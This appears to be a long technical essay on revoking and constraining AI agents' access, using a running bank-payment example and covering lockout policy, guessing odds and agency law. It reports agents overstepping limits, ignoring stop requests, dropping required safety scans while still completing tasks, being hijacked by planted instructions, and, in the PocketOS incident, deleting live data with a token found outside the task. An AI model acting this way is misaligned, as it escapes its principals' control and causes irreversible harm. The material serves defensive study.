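Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues for the later check in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. In this design, a service applies a change only if a complete justification for it holds at that moment. The grant must be live and cover this exact effect, the facts it depended on must still be true, earlier steps must be finished, and the path by which the request arrived must not have been cancelled. The service checks all this and applies the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between.

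The facts that permit an action must all belong to the same justification. Suppose Dana approves a payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and Omar approves the payment but later withdraws his approval. The bank should not pay, because Dana's approval covers only version 7 and Omar has withdrawn his approval for version 8. A bank that checked each fact separately would pay, because Dana's approval is still in force and version 8 is current.

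The bank can't include an approval held by another service in its own indivisible step, so the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact effect. The reservation expires after a set time, and the bank uses it up as it pays. It can stay valid after access is revoked. If it lasts ten seconds and Dana revokes access two seconds after it is issued, the payment can still go through for about eight more seconds, give or take any difference between the clocks. For the four o'clock run, the bank should request reservations at four, since one issued at three would have to last an hour.

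Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security notices about three agent products. In 12 cases the product did something the approval didn't cover, and in five an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For instance, one product ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy against it. Thirteen of the notices concern a single product, so they don't measure how common the problem is.

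In his tests with an approval service and a separate ticket service, checking the approval just before the write failed to stop the unauthorized change in all 15 runs where the approval was withdrawn between the check and the write. The design with reservations refused the change in all 15. Those withdrawals came before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the tests don't show what happens when a reservation outlives revocation. The extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

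Telling the agent about the change is a weaker safeguard. When an approval or another required fact changed mid-task without notice to the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, those counts fell to one and zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still made an unauthorized change in 15 runs, down from 26, mostly because it had sent the request before the notice could arrive.

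### What a revocation receipt establishes

A check at four o'clock is only as good as the bank's information about the grant. The study of blocked revocation notices by Liu and colleagues divides the path of a revocation into six stages:

1. The identity provider records the revocation.
2. It queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the credential and confirms this.
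6. No forbidden effect occurs at any gateway during a set period.

A receipt from any of the first four stages can't show that the revocation is complete. Two cases can have identical records up to the moment the receiver stores the notice, after which every gateway blocks the agent in the first case, while in the second a broken link leaves one gateway open and a payment goes through. Someone who sees only those shared records can't tell the cases apart, so if they call the revocation complete, they will be wrong in the second case.

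The researchers also tried this with a live agent running gpt-4.1-mini on file and database tasks, revoking its access after its first tool call. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, the gateways denied all 31 later calls and the agent made no changes. When the receiver stored the notice but didn't pass it on, all 344 later calls went through, and the agent made 145 changes it was no longer authorized to make. The agent completed only four of the 60 tasks, so the test is weak evidence about competent agents.

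In eight test cases, a rule that treats storage as completion wrongly declared seven complete, and a rule that waits for all the gateways' confirmations did so for five. The full six-stage rule made no mistakes, but the researchers ran this comparison afterwards on cases they had written themselves. Even a correct result applies only to the listed gateways and calls during the period observed.

### A payment with an unknown outcome

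After revocation, the agent can no longer use its credential to check what happened to the transfer that timed out, so Dana or someone at the bank has to look it up by its reference number.

Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation of this kind. Before the bank sets a fence, "not found" could mean that the payment request hasn't arrived yet. A fence removes most of this uncertainty. Once it is set, either the bank's log shows that the bank accepted the payment before the fence, or the log shows no acceptance and the bank will reject any later attempt under the old grant.

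### Two helpers and one purchase

Suppose the firm approves the purchase of one printer, and two helpers each receive permission to buy it. Santos-Grueiro's rule could accept both permissions and leave the firm with two printers, because the rule doesn't use up the original approval unless the policy declares that approval single-use. To prevent this, the shop or a shared ledger has to reserve the purchase in a single step, as with a shared action budget.

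Version numbers can reliably settle competing requests. Santos-Grueiro sent 7,200 bursts of 16 requests, with each burst aimed at one record, and exactly one request per burst took effect. The first change gave the record a new version number, which made the other 15 requests out of date.

If Dana revokes the first helper's access after it has reserved the purchase, releasing the reservation at once would let the second helper buy the printer. That is safe only if the first helper's order has definitely failed. If its outcome is unknown, the ledger should keep the reservation until someone finds out whether the order went through. If Dana no longer wants a printer, she has to revoke both helpers' access.

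### Data the agent has already read

A bank statement that an agent has copied stays readable after revocation, even though revocation can make a copied credential useless. Copies may be in a file the agent saved, a snapshot, the model provider's logs or a message to a helper. Zhu and Wang's certificate does not cover information already observed, and Santos-Grueiro excludes information already disclosed.

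The operator can delete its copies and confirm this in writing, but the bank can't verify the deletion remotely. It is therefore better to limit what an agent can read from the start than to rely on a thorough clean-up later. Dana's agent, for example, needs incoming invoices but could do its job without downloading last year's statements.

### A supplier who relies on the agent

For several months, Dana's firm has also let the agent order paper by email from Hartley Paper. At 3:40, twenty minutes after Dana revokes its access to the bank, the agent orders £900 of paper using an email address that the operator runs. The bank will not let the agent pay, but the firm may still owe the money.

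The law of agency distinguishes an agent's actual authority from its apparent (or ostensible) authority, which is the authority it appears to have because of how its principal, the person or firm it represents, has behaved. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, revocation ends only actual authority, so a principal who has presented an AI agent as authorized stays bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The paper cites the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* and the 1879 English case *Drew v Nunn*, in which the principal's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still bound to a trader who didn't know he was insane.

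Both authorities concern human agents, and the same paper says that an AI agent isn't legally an agent. A court might extend the doctrine to AI agents by analogy, or treat the order as the firm's own message sent through software. Either approach could leave the firm liable if Hartley Paper had no reason to doubt the order.

The obvious remedy is to give the other parties notice of the revocation. The paper proposes a system that sends each revocation to their software. It also proposes contracts under which this counts as notice, but acknowledges that for anybody outside such a contract, the effect would depend on legislation. The authors designed the system and refer to a patent application for part of it, so they have an interest in its adoption. Dana can get much of the benefit by emailing her suppliers, if somebody can tell her which ones the agent has dealt with.

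### What each party must do

Before Dana can say that the agent has stopped, three parties have work to do.

| Party | What it must do | What it should give Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity provider | Retire the grant and its refresh token; cancel the tokens of helpers that depend only on this grant; notify every service that accepts them | A list of the cancelled tokens and of the services that have confirmed the block |
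| Bank | Set a fence; cancel the 12 queued transfers, or hold them until Dana decides; look up the one that timed out; let outstanding reservations expire | The time of the fence, the status of each of the 13 transfers, and confirmation that nothing has gone through since |
| Agent's operator | Stop the agent and the helpers' work for it; delete retries, timers and scheduled jobs; remove saved snapshots and copies of bank data | A record of what it stopped and deleted, and a list of the suppliers that the agent has contacted |

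The bank should block new transfers from the agent and its helpers before it cancels the queued ones, or a helper could add more after the queue is cleared. It should do both before four o'clock without waiting for the operator to stop the agent's software, since stopping the software doesn't affect transfers the bank already has.

Once the identity provider and the bank have finished, Dana can say that the agent cannot make any more payments from this account. Before she can say it has stopped running, she also needs the operator to confirm it, because the identity provider and the bank cannot see whether it is still running. If any of the 27 completed payments were wrong, she has to ask the suppliers for the money back.

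## Lockout after failed attempts

Cutting off an agent's credential does not stop its software. If Dana changes her bank password to shut the agent out, the agent may keep submitting the old one until its operator intervenes. If the bank counts failed attempts, it soon blocks all sign-ins to her account. Engineers designed lockout to stop people from guessing passwords, but an agent that keeps submitting an outdated password can also trigger it within minutes.

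### Lockout, throttling, quotas and circuit breakers

While a lockout lasts, even the correct password fails. Lockout works against online guessing, in which every guess must go through the service. An attacker who steals the service's password file can test guesses on their own computer, where no lockout applies.

Several other limits can stop or slow an agent in much the same way.

| Limit | What triggers it | What it does |
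| --- | --- | --- |
| Lockout | A set number of failed sign-ins | Refuses all sign-ins for a time or until a reset |
| Throttling | Frequent attempts or requests | Makes each one wait |
| Request quota | A set number of requests in a period, successful or not | Refuses more until the next period |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated failures of any kind, including time-outs | Stops a program from sending requests |

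A circuit breaker usually sits in the software that sends the requests. After a few failures in a row, it "opens" and blocks further requests. After a pause, it lets one trial request through, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes. It is meant to contain faults, for instance by keeping the agent from calling the bank's server thousands of times while the server is down.

A service can combine several responses to failed sign-ins. A US government rule for contractors, which CSF Tools' *03.01.08* reproduces, lets an organization lock the account for a set time, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt or notify an administrator.

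### Wrong credentials and forbidden actions

HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, has separate status codes for two kinds of refusal. Code 401 means the request lacks a valid credential. Code 403 means the service understood the request but refuses to carry it out, typically because the user or program lacks permission. The bank should answer 401 if Dana's agent presents an expired token, and 403 if the agent presents a valid token for payments but tries to open a new account.

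Most lockouts count only failed authentication, so the agent could ask to open a new account and be refused 500 times without raising the lockout counter. Even counting every 401 would be imprecise, because the step-up challenge also uses that code when the token is genuine but Dana's last sign-in is too old.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control system that intercepts each of an agent's calls, determines which permissions the call needs, and refuses authorization if the user has not granted them. In one example, a user asks an agent to find room on a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. The system would block the deletion unless the user had granted permission for it. The decision depends only on the permissions needed and granted, so the agent gets the same result on its thousandth attempt as on its first. This is enough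 to protect the calendar, but a thousand attempts to delete something would also be worth reporting to the user, and a lockout counter would miss them.

### Thresholds in current use

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, cover lockout in the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. An authenticator can be a password, a code generator or a key. Unless a more specific rule applies, a service must allow "no more than 100" consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator on one account. It must enforce the limit by disabling the authenticator, which stays disabled until the owner registers it again.

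Agencies may set a limit lower than 100. NIST says it chose that figure to balance the chance of a correct guess, for instance of a six-digit code, against the trouble of account recovery when an owner exceeds the limit. Sending a new code does not reset the count of failed attempts, but a successful sign-in should.

Microsoft sets much lower thresholds in Entra and makes the lock temporary. By default, an account locks after ten failures, or three for US government customers. The first lock lasts one minute. If the first attempt after a lock also fails, the account locks again, and repeated locks grow longer at a rate Microsoft does not disclose. ASD's *Password protection*, part of the same Australian template that allows unlimited devices, sets the threshold at five failures and the lock at 60 seconds.

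Entra stores hashes (scrambled forms) of the last three wrong passwords and doesn't count repeats of them toward a lockout. This doesn't work for firms that use pass-through authentication, in which the firm's own servers check the passwords.

Only about 25% to 30% of the 18,000 sites tested in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* limited the rate of sign-in attempts.

### How often people fail to sign in

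Lockout thresholds depend on an assumption about how often honest people get their passwords wrong. Brostoff and Sasse (2003), in *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, examined ten weeks of sign-in records for 386 users of a system that had no lockout. According to Tian, Herley and Schechter (2018), in *StopGuessing*, these users were undergraduates who averaged 34.5 attempts each, of which 3.3 (9.6%) failed.

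Brostoff and Sasse predicted that allowing ten attempts instead of three would reduce requests for password reminders by up to 44%. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) reports that the change would have let in hardly any more attackers. According to the summary in *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020), a three-attempt limit would have unfairly locked out 31% of users.

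If each attempt had failed independently at the 9.6% rate, only about 3% of users would have had three failures in a row during the ten weeks, rather than 31%. Failures evidently cluster, as one would expect when people forget a password and try several they use elsewhere. The threshold therefore has to allow for occasional runs of failures as well as isolated typing errors.

Later measurements roughly agree on the rate. Herley and Schechter cite one in which typing errors alone caused 4.5% of attempts to fail, or 9% on touchscreens. *DALock* (2020) draws on two studies in which about 7.5% of attempts were mistakes, at least 68% of them probably typing errors. In *The Sticky Problem of Measuring Passwords* (2022), Sanusi Bohuk, Islam and colleagues recorded 34 million sign-in requests at two universities and found that typing errors accounted for 30% of the failures at one of them. This share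 is probably lower because they counted all failed requests, including those from attackers.

None of this establishes the best threshold. *You have three tries before lockout* says that thresholds are hard to test on live accounts because a service often can't tell whether the owner or an intruder made a failed attempt. It proposes testing them in simulation instead.

Unlike a person, an agent that reads its password from a file makes no typing errors. It almost never fails to log in while the password is current, but every attempt fails once somebody changes the password.

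### Guessing a six-digit code

Suppose a program already has Dana's password and needs the six-digit code from her phone. The bank allows five tries every 15 minutes. There are 96 such periods in a day, so the program can make 480 tries a day, or 175,200 a year. Each try has one chance in a million, and if the code changes between tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^175,200 ≈ 16%

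A person could type 480 codes in 80 minutes at ten seconds each, but would have to return to the keyboard 96 times a day, including at night, for a year. Temporary lockout therefore relies partly on people giving up. This weakness predates language models. Willison (2004), in *Defending web applications against dictionary attacks*, named automated scripts as the largest risk.

The table applies the same calculation to other rules.

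| Rule | Most guesses in a year | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 failures an hour | 876,000 | 58% |
| One guess a minute | 525,600 | 41% |
| Five tries every 15 minutes | 175,200 | 16% |
| Three tries, then a 24-hour lock | 1,095 | 0.1% |
| 100 failures in total | 100 | 0.01% |
| A one-second delay that doubles after each failure | 25 | 0.0025% |

The limit of 100 guesses an hour comes from version 4 of a widely used security checklist, OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*. It may be adequate for a strong password, but it is far too loose for a six-digit code. Herley and Schechter report that one guess a minute is the slower end of a range the US Department of Defense recommended in 1985. Doubling the delay after each failure works best in theory, but an owner who tries to sign in after somebody else has failed 20 times may have to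 wait six days.

A cumulative ceiling nearly eliminates the chance of success. At five tries every 15 minutes, the program would reach 100 failures in under five hours, and the bank would then disable the code. NIST's ceiling is slightly weaker than a limit on total failures because it counts only consecutive ones, and each successful sign-in should reset the count. The program could stop at 99 failures and wait for Dana to sign in. If it did this once each working day for 250 days, it could make 24,750 guesses and would have about a 2.4% chance of success, though it would have to detect when she had signed in.

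A ceiling on failed attempts can also become ineffective when a service combines it with other lockout rules. Strivacity's *Brute-force protections*, documentation for a sign-in product, describes a temporary and a permanent lock that an administrator can use together. Both counters return to zero when a temporary lock expires. If the temporary lock starts at five failures and the permanent one at 100, the permanent lock's count would apparently never get past five.

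Passwords are easier to guess than random codes because many people choose the same ones. According to Herley and Schechter, about 100 common passwords cover around 5% of accounts. An attacker could try all of them within NIST's limit on failed attempts, so NIST also requires services to reject common passwords when users choose them. An attacker can also make one guess at each of a million accounts, which a counter on each account won't detect because no account has more than one failure.

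### An agent with an old password

Even without an attacker, Dana's agent can lock her bank account if she changes her password and forgets to update the agent. The agent runs every 15 minutes and tries its stored password up to three times per run. The bank locks an account for 20 minutes after five failures and resets the count when the lock expires.

| Time | Event | Failures counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
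| 8:55 | Dana changes her password | 0 |
| 9:00 | The agent submits the old password three times | 3 |
| 9:15 | The agent submits it twice more, and the bank locks the account | 5 |
| 9:20 | Dana enters the new password correctly, and the bank refuses her | 5 |
| 9:30 | The agent tries again and finds the account locked | 5 |
| 9:35 | The lock expires | 0 |
| 9:45 | The agent submits the old password three times | 3 |
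| 10:00 | The agent submits it twice more, and the bank locks the account | 5 |

The pattern repeats every 45 minutes, so the account is locked for about 44% of the day. If Dana signs in at 9:50, she resets the count and postpones the next lock from 10:00 to 10:15.

A higher threshold would help a forgetful person, who eventually remembers her password or asks for a new one. It only delays the lockout when an agent keeps repeating the same mistake. With a threshold of ten, the agent would lock the account in its fourth run, at 9:45. If the bank applied only NIST's ceiling of 100 failures, the agent would reach it at 5:15 p.m. unless Dana signed in with her password before then. The bank would then disable her password.

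Ordinary software caused this problem long before agents did. C&CZ's *Password lock-out only after 10 false attempts* (2014) reported that a Dutch university's science faculty had raised its lockout threshold from three failures to ten. It also reminded users who change their password to think of every device that stores it.

Tian and colleagues simulated a similar fault at a large service, with programs that each submitted an outdated password every five minutes for a day, or 288 times. Dana's agent would make as many attempts in a day without lockouts. The simulated service blocked network addresses instead of accounts, and the simulated attackers made about one guess every ten minutes from each address. When the service counted every failure, it blocked the outdated programs before it blocked any attackers. The researchers say they had seen the same thing when managing real systems.

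Their remedy is to count each wrong password only once per account. An attacker learns nothing by repeating a password that has already failed, so ignoring repeats gives him no advantage. In the simulations, this and stricter limits for accounts with common passwords were the two most effective changes. It is harder to build than it sounds, because a large service may have thousands of sign-in servers that would all need access to a record of the passwords already tried. Storing wrong passwords is also risky, since one may be a single letter away from the right one.

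Dana's agent keeps submitting the same wrong password, so it would never lock her account under Entra's default rule, which doesn't count repeats of the last three wrong passwords. The agent would lock the account if the firm used pass-through authentication. It might also lock the account if it cycled through four old passwords, because Entra would have dropped the first from its record by the time the agent tried it again.

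A circuit breaker in the agent's software could also prevent the lockout, but only if it handles a rejected password differently from an outage. Suppose the breaker opens after two failures and then allows one trial request every 15 minutes. The bank's count of failed attempts is two after the first run and reaches five at the third trial, at 9:45. Retrying later makes sense for an outage, which usually ends by itself, but a wrong password will keep failing, so the breaker should remain open until somebody supplies a new one.

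### Counting by account, device or agent

A service that counts failed attempts must choose what to tie the count to. The table shows the results of three choices, again with a threshold of five.

| Counter attached to | Dana's agent with the old password | Dana | A stranger who guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Blocked in the second run | Blocked too | Five guesses per lock period |
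| Device | Blocked in the second run if it keeps its browser storage, never if each run starts with empty storage | Can sign in, unless the agent runs on her laptop | Five guesses from each apparently new device |
| Agent | Blocked in the second run | Can sign in | Needs a separate limit |

Unlike a device cap, counting failed attempts per account limits the total number of guesses, however many copies of a program make them. But the count includes attempts by everyone who uses the account, so her agent's failures can lock Dana out.

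Counting failures by device separates the two only if they use different devices. An agent that starts each run with an empty browser never gets past three failures.

Counting failures by agent suits Dana best, but the bank must know which agent is acting before it checks the password. The agent has to prove its identity with its own credential, because a stranger could send a different agent name with every guess. Some programs that use OAuth already prove their identity this way when they request tokens, so an identity provider could count failures for each program. But if every customer's copy of the agent shares one registration, a fault in Dana's copy could lock out everyone else's.

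NIST's ceiling uses a fourth method, which counts failures for each authenticator. If the agent reaches the limit on Dana's password, the bank has to disable the password, but she can still sign in with a passkey if the bank accepts one alone. A bank could sensibly combine these methods by setting a low threshold for each identified agent and a higher ceiling for each authenticator. The agent's mistakes would then rarely affect Dana, and the ceiling would still limit a stranger's guesses.

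### Shutting out the owner

Lockout also lets anyone who knows a username keep the owner out of her account by entering wrong passwords, as Willison pointed out in 2004. *Passlab* (2020) raises the same objection to argue for allowing as many attempts as security permits. On many sites the username is an email address, and Dana has given hers to every supplier. An attacker who tries the same few common passwords on every account could lock out all of a service's users at once.

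Most lockouts are temporary, partly for this reason. But a program could still keep Dana's bank account locked almost continuously by sending five wrong passwords every 20 minutes, or 360 a day, which a person would tire of doing.

A better approach is to treat likely owners differently from strangers. Entra counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so failures from abroad needn't block Dana at her office, although Microsoft doesn't guarantee that a genuine user will never be locked out. Tian and colleagues give credit to a browser with a cookie from an earlier successful sign-in, which roughly halved the errors in their simulations. The owner may also have another way back in. In Entra, resetting a forgotten password ends the lock at once.

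These measures work less well against Dana's own agent. If it runs in her browser, it has her cookie and her location, so the bank treats its failures as hers. If it runs in the cloud, the bank can more easily tell the two apart, but it may also treat the agent as an unrecognized user even when its password is correct. Resetting her password again would end the lock for Dana, but the agent would start a new count of failed attempts on its next run.

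The objection holds for a lockout rule that has a low threshold and counts every failure, including repeats of the same wrong guess. It is much weaker against a rule that ignores repeats, distinguishes familiar devices from unfamiliar ones and gives the owner a second way to sign in. Removing lockout would be worse for any account with a short code or a common password.

### Does lockout restrain an agent?

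One might hope that the bank's lockout would also limit the harm that Dana's agent can do. The argument would run as follows:

1. An agent that is about to do harm first fails to sign in.
2. The service counts those failures.
3. The agent can't escape the count.
4. Once the service locks it out, the agent can't act.
5. Therefore lockout limits the harm that the agent can do.

The first premise, that an agent will have failed attempts before it does harm, is the weakest. Dana's agent has a working credential, so it can do harm without any failed attempts. The premise holds when the agent tries to go beyond the access it was given, for instance by guessing the password to Omar's account, or when its credential has stopped working.

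The service may not count failed attempts either. Most sites in the large measurement did not limit sign-in attempts, and a lockout on the sign-in page doesn't cover requests made with an API key. If the service counts failures by device, the agent can avoid the limit by starting with an empty browser. Counting by account prevents this, but a program that tries other accounts gets a new count for each.

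A lockout blocks only new sign-ins. An agent that already has an open session or an access token can usually continue until the session ends or the token expires. Dana could be locked out of the bank at 9:20 while another copy of her agent, which signed in before she changed her password, keeps paying invoices. An agent may also look for another route after a refusal.

The conclusion therefore holds only for agents that are guessing or whose credentials no longer work. Scopes, payment limits and revocation matter far more than lockout when an agent has a valid credential.

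### Tokens that nobody can guess

Counting failed attempts adds almost no protection against guessing access tokens and API keys, because they are normally long random strings. NIST requires a limit on failed attempts at a one-time code only if the code has less than 64 bits of randomness. A 64-bit value has about 18 billion billion possibilities. A program that made a million guesses a second for a year would have about one chance in 585,000 of finding a particular value, and many tokens are longer than 64 bits.

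Failed attempts can still be informative, because programs don't make typing errors. When the bank rejects a token, the token has probably expired, somebody has revoked or replaced it, or the program is using a token meant for something else. Expiry is routine, since software often discovers that a token has expired when a service rejects it, and the bank can recognize its own expired tokens and exclude them. Repeated use of a revoked token suggests that somebody forgot to stop the software. Use of another account's key suggests that the agent has picked up a credential it shouldn't have, which might happen through a fault or because somebody has diverted the agent with instructions planted in an invoice. The decoy key in Ghifiardi's laboratory worked on the same principle.

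Security teams already use lockouts as a signal. The software company Elastic has a detection rule, *Microsoft Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, that runs every 15 minutes, searches the past hour's records and rates an unusual number of lockouts as high severity. It flags them as possible password guessing, but several agents with outdated passwords could produce the same pattern. An investigator would want to know whether the failures repeat one old password or try many different ones, so a service that ignores repeats when deciding on lockouts should still record and report them. Otherwise Dana's agent could fail 288 times a day without locking anyone out, and she might learn of it only when a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice.

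## What agents do when access is refused

Suppose Dana's agent tries to pay Hartley Paper £412 by instant transfer, and the bank refuses because the agent's token covers only ordinary transfers. The agent could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What Dana's agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Stop and report | Leaves the invoice unpaid and tells Dana why |
| Ask for permission | Asks Dana to allow instant transfers and waits for her answer |
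| Repeat | Sends the same request again |
| Take another permitted route | Pays by ordinary transfer, which its token covers |
| Use authority that nobody gave it | Finds Dana's saved password, signs in as her and makes the instant transfer |

An agent that stops or asks leaves the decision to Dana, but if it does either too readily, it saves her little work. Repeating the request can help after an outage, but not when the agent lacks permission.

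When access is refused, the user often wants the agent to try another permitted route. Dana probably doesn't mind whether Hartley Paper is paid in ten seconds or the next morning, and she would be annoyed if the agent left the invoice unpaid over that difference. Using her password also gets the invoice paid, so a developer who counts only finished tasks would score it the same as the permitted route.

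The difference is whether Dana had given permission. She had already allowed the agent to make ordinary transfers when the bank refused the instant one, but she had never allowed it to use her password, and being able to read the password didn't give it permission.

A permitted route can still be wrong if it defeats the purpose of the refusal. Suppose the bank requires Dana's approval for any payment above £5,000, and the agent splits a £6,000 payment into two of £3,000. Its token permits both payments, but the agent has sent £6,000 without the approval the rule was meant to ensure. An agent therefore has to work out why the bank refused before it tries another route, and the error message may not include the reason.

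### Asking an agent to stay out

Services normally either accept a credential or reject it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested an intermediate option, in which the server accepts the credential but displays a request that AI agents withdraw. The idea comes from robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask search engines' crawlers to skip certain pages, and compliance is likewise voluntary.

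The agents had the harmless task of logging in to a server and reporting how full its disk was. The login worked and the commands were available, so the only reason to stop was a notice. It began with a line in a fixed format that software can recognize, followed by a plain statement that this was a production system (one in live use) and that automated access was prohibited. Each of five models had 20 runs with this notice.

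| Model | Runs in which it withdrew |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 in which it registered the notice |

Compliance ranged from 55% to 100% among the four models that reliably received the notice. Llama mostly produced garbled output and never connected, so its result is weak evidence of whether it would obey. Without a notice, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice very likely caused the withdrawals.

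Munirathinam also tried two milder notices, one that asked agents to slow down and one that only warned them. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs with these notices, so the models distinguished a request to leave from a request to take care. The milder notices had no visible effect. Agents asked to slow down ran about as many commands as agents that saw no notice, and in 100 runs no agent passed the warning on to its user. A service that wants a person to read a warning should therefore send it to that person directly.

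In a smaller experiment, the agent was told in its instructions that the server's owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five. Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs, treating the server's notice as more authoritative than the claim in its instructions. Both the notice and the claim were plain text that the agents could not verify. Withdrawing is safer if somebody made the claim up, though GPT-4o's choice to go ahead is right if the owner really did authorize the check.

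### Asking a running agent to stop

Munirathinam then tested how agents respond when told to stop mid-task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were asked to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes and write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop, issue no more commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

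In all 40 runs, the agent kept working after the request to stop. On average, the agents ran about two and a half more commands, roughly the rest of the task. No agent mentioned the request when it appeared in the command output. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation mentioned it, but they tended to do so in their summary, after finishing the work.

In the same setup, with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%). It acknowledged the notice in 19 runs, so in at least three it continued despite acknowledging it. GPT-4o mini stopped in none of 20 runs when Munirathinam repeated its test alongside Gemini's.

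An agent has a good reason to ignore instructions in command output. Anyone could have written them, and an agent that obeys them is easy to hijack, as happened with the instructions planted in a public bug report on GitHub. A malicious server could also manipulate an agent with a false stop notice. But this doesn't explain why agents ignored notices that arrived in the conversation, where they normally receive their instructions.

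A program outside the model stopped agents more reliably. It scanned everything the agent's tools returned and ended the run as soon as it found the stop notice. On a simulated task, it stopped all 120 runs that contained the notice, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without it. On the same task without the program, the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's.

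The 120 successes follow from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the program finds the notice. They confirm that the code worked with six real models, but they don't measure the models' behaviour. The method also works only if the agent's operator runs the program. Dana's bank can't install it on somebody else's computer, but it can refuse requests once someone has revoked the agent's credential.

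Nearly all the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may respond differently. In Santos-Grueiro's more recent tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made an unauthorized change after a notice that an approval had changed. But age doesn't fully explain the results, because in Munirathinam's simulated task every model except Gemini, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped by itself in at most five of 20 runs.

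### When a protective step fails

An agent can also meet an obstacle that nobody intended as a refusal. Suppose Dana's firm requires a scan for confidential information before any file leaves the company, and the scanner is down when the agent needs to send a report to the auditor. The agent may use another approved scanner, but it must not send the report unscanned, even though that would also complete the task.

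*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in three kinds of work. Agents had to scan files before uploading them, copy a file before changing it, or validate access before querying a database. The researchers judged each run by its effects, not by the list of tools the agent used, because the same tools can produce different results. For example, an agent that edits a file before copying it uses the same two tools as one that copies first, and it also produces a backup file, but the original is lost.

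The main experiment covered seven models and 12 tasks in 756 runs. Some runs had no faults, some had faults at random, and some had faults in the protective step. The table counts the runs that ended normally.

| Condition | Runs | Dropped the protection after a fault | Lacked the protection for any reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No faults | 251 | Not applicable | 33.5% |
| Random faults | 247 | 9 (3.6%) | 37.2% |
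| Faults in the protective step | 249 | 41 (16.5%) | 49.4% |

Agents in the two conditions ran into faults at different rates, which slightly complicates the comparison between 41 and 9. The last column is at least as worrying, because agents lacked the required protection in a third of the runs without faults (84 of 251).

GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with faults in the protective step, it had worked without the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with such faults. Both models would get a perfect score if only their behaviour after a fault were counted.

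In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped the protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. If Dana's agent did this, the auditor would receive the report on time and Dana would see nothing unusual.

In a further 1,296 runs with four models, the researchers varied what the agent learned about the failure. When told plainly that the protective step had failed, agents went on without the protection in 43 of 143 runs. They did the same in 44 of 143 runs when told the step was incomplete, and in 48 of 142 when told its status was unknown. Better evidence didn't reliably stop them either. In 68 runs, agents continued after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

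Some models dropped the protection more often when the step could fail repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the step could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.

### Blocking the unprotected action

Ma and colleagues then placed a gate in front of each sensitive action. For an upload, the gate checks that a valid scan and authorization cover the file's current contents and the upload's destination. It makes the same check whichever tool the agent uses, and repeats it just before the upload in case the file has changed since the scan.

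They compared three setups in 864 runs with four models: no gate, a gate that returned a generic refusal, and the same gate with guidance on how to satisfy the requirement. All 97 losses of protection occurred without a gate. As with Munirathinam's program, a gate that covers every route should produce this result, so the lack of losses in the other 576 runs mainly shows that the gate worked in the test system. It would not protect against a tool that bypassed it.

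The experiment is more informative about how a gate affects useful work. Without a gate, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks when the protective step failed, but the protection was in place for only seven of those 30. With a gate, an agent can't finish by skipping the protection, so it must find an acceptable alternative or leave the task undone.

Guidance helped some models find the alternative. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with generic refusals and 21 of 33 with guidance, although the statistical uncertainty is wide enough that the true improvement could be zero. DeepSeek Flash improved more clearly, from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve because it completed nearly every task with generic refusals.

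All three setups gave agents the same tools for recovering from a failure. The models that improved could have found the permitted route without guidance, but often didn't.

### PocketOS

Agents in these tests skipped a required step. In April 2026, an agent found a credential that nobody had given it for the task and deleted a company's live data.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. It used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and stored its data with the cloud company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April.

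The fullest account is a long post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, which heise online's *AI agent deletes data* summarizes. According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says his company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway had not warned him it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed live data and backups, leaving PocketOS with only a three-month-old backup.

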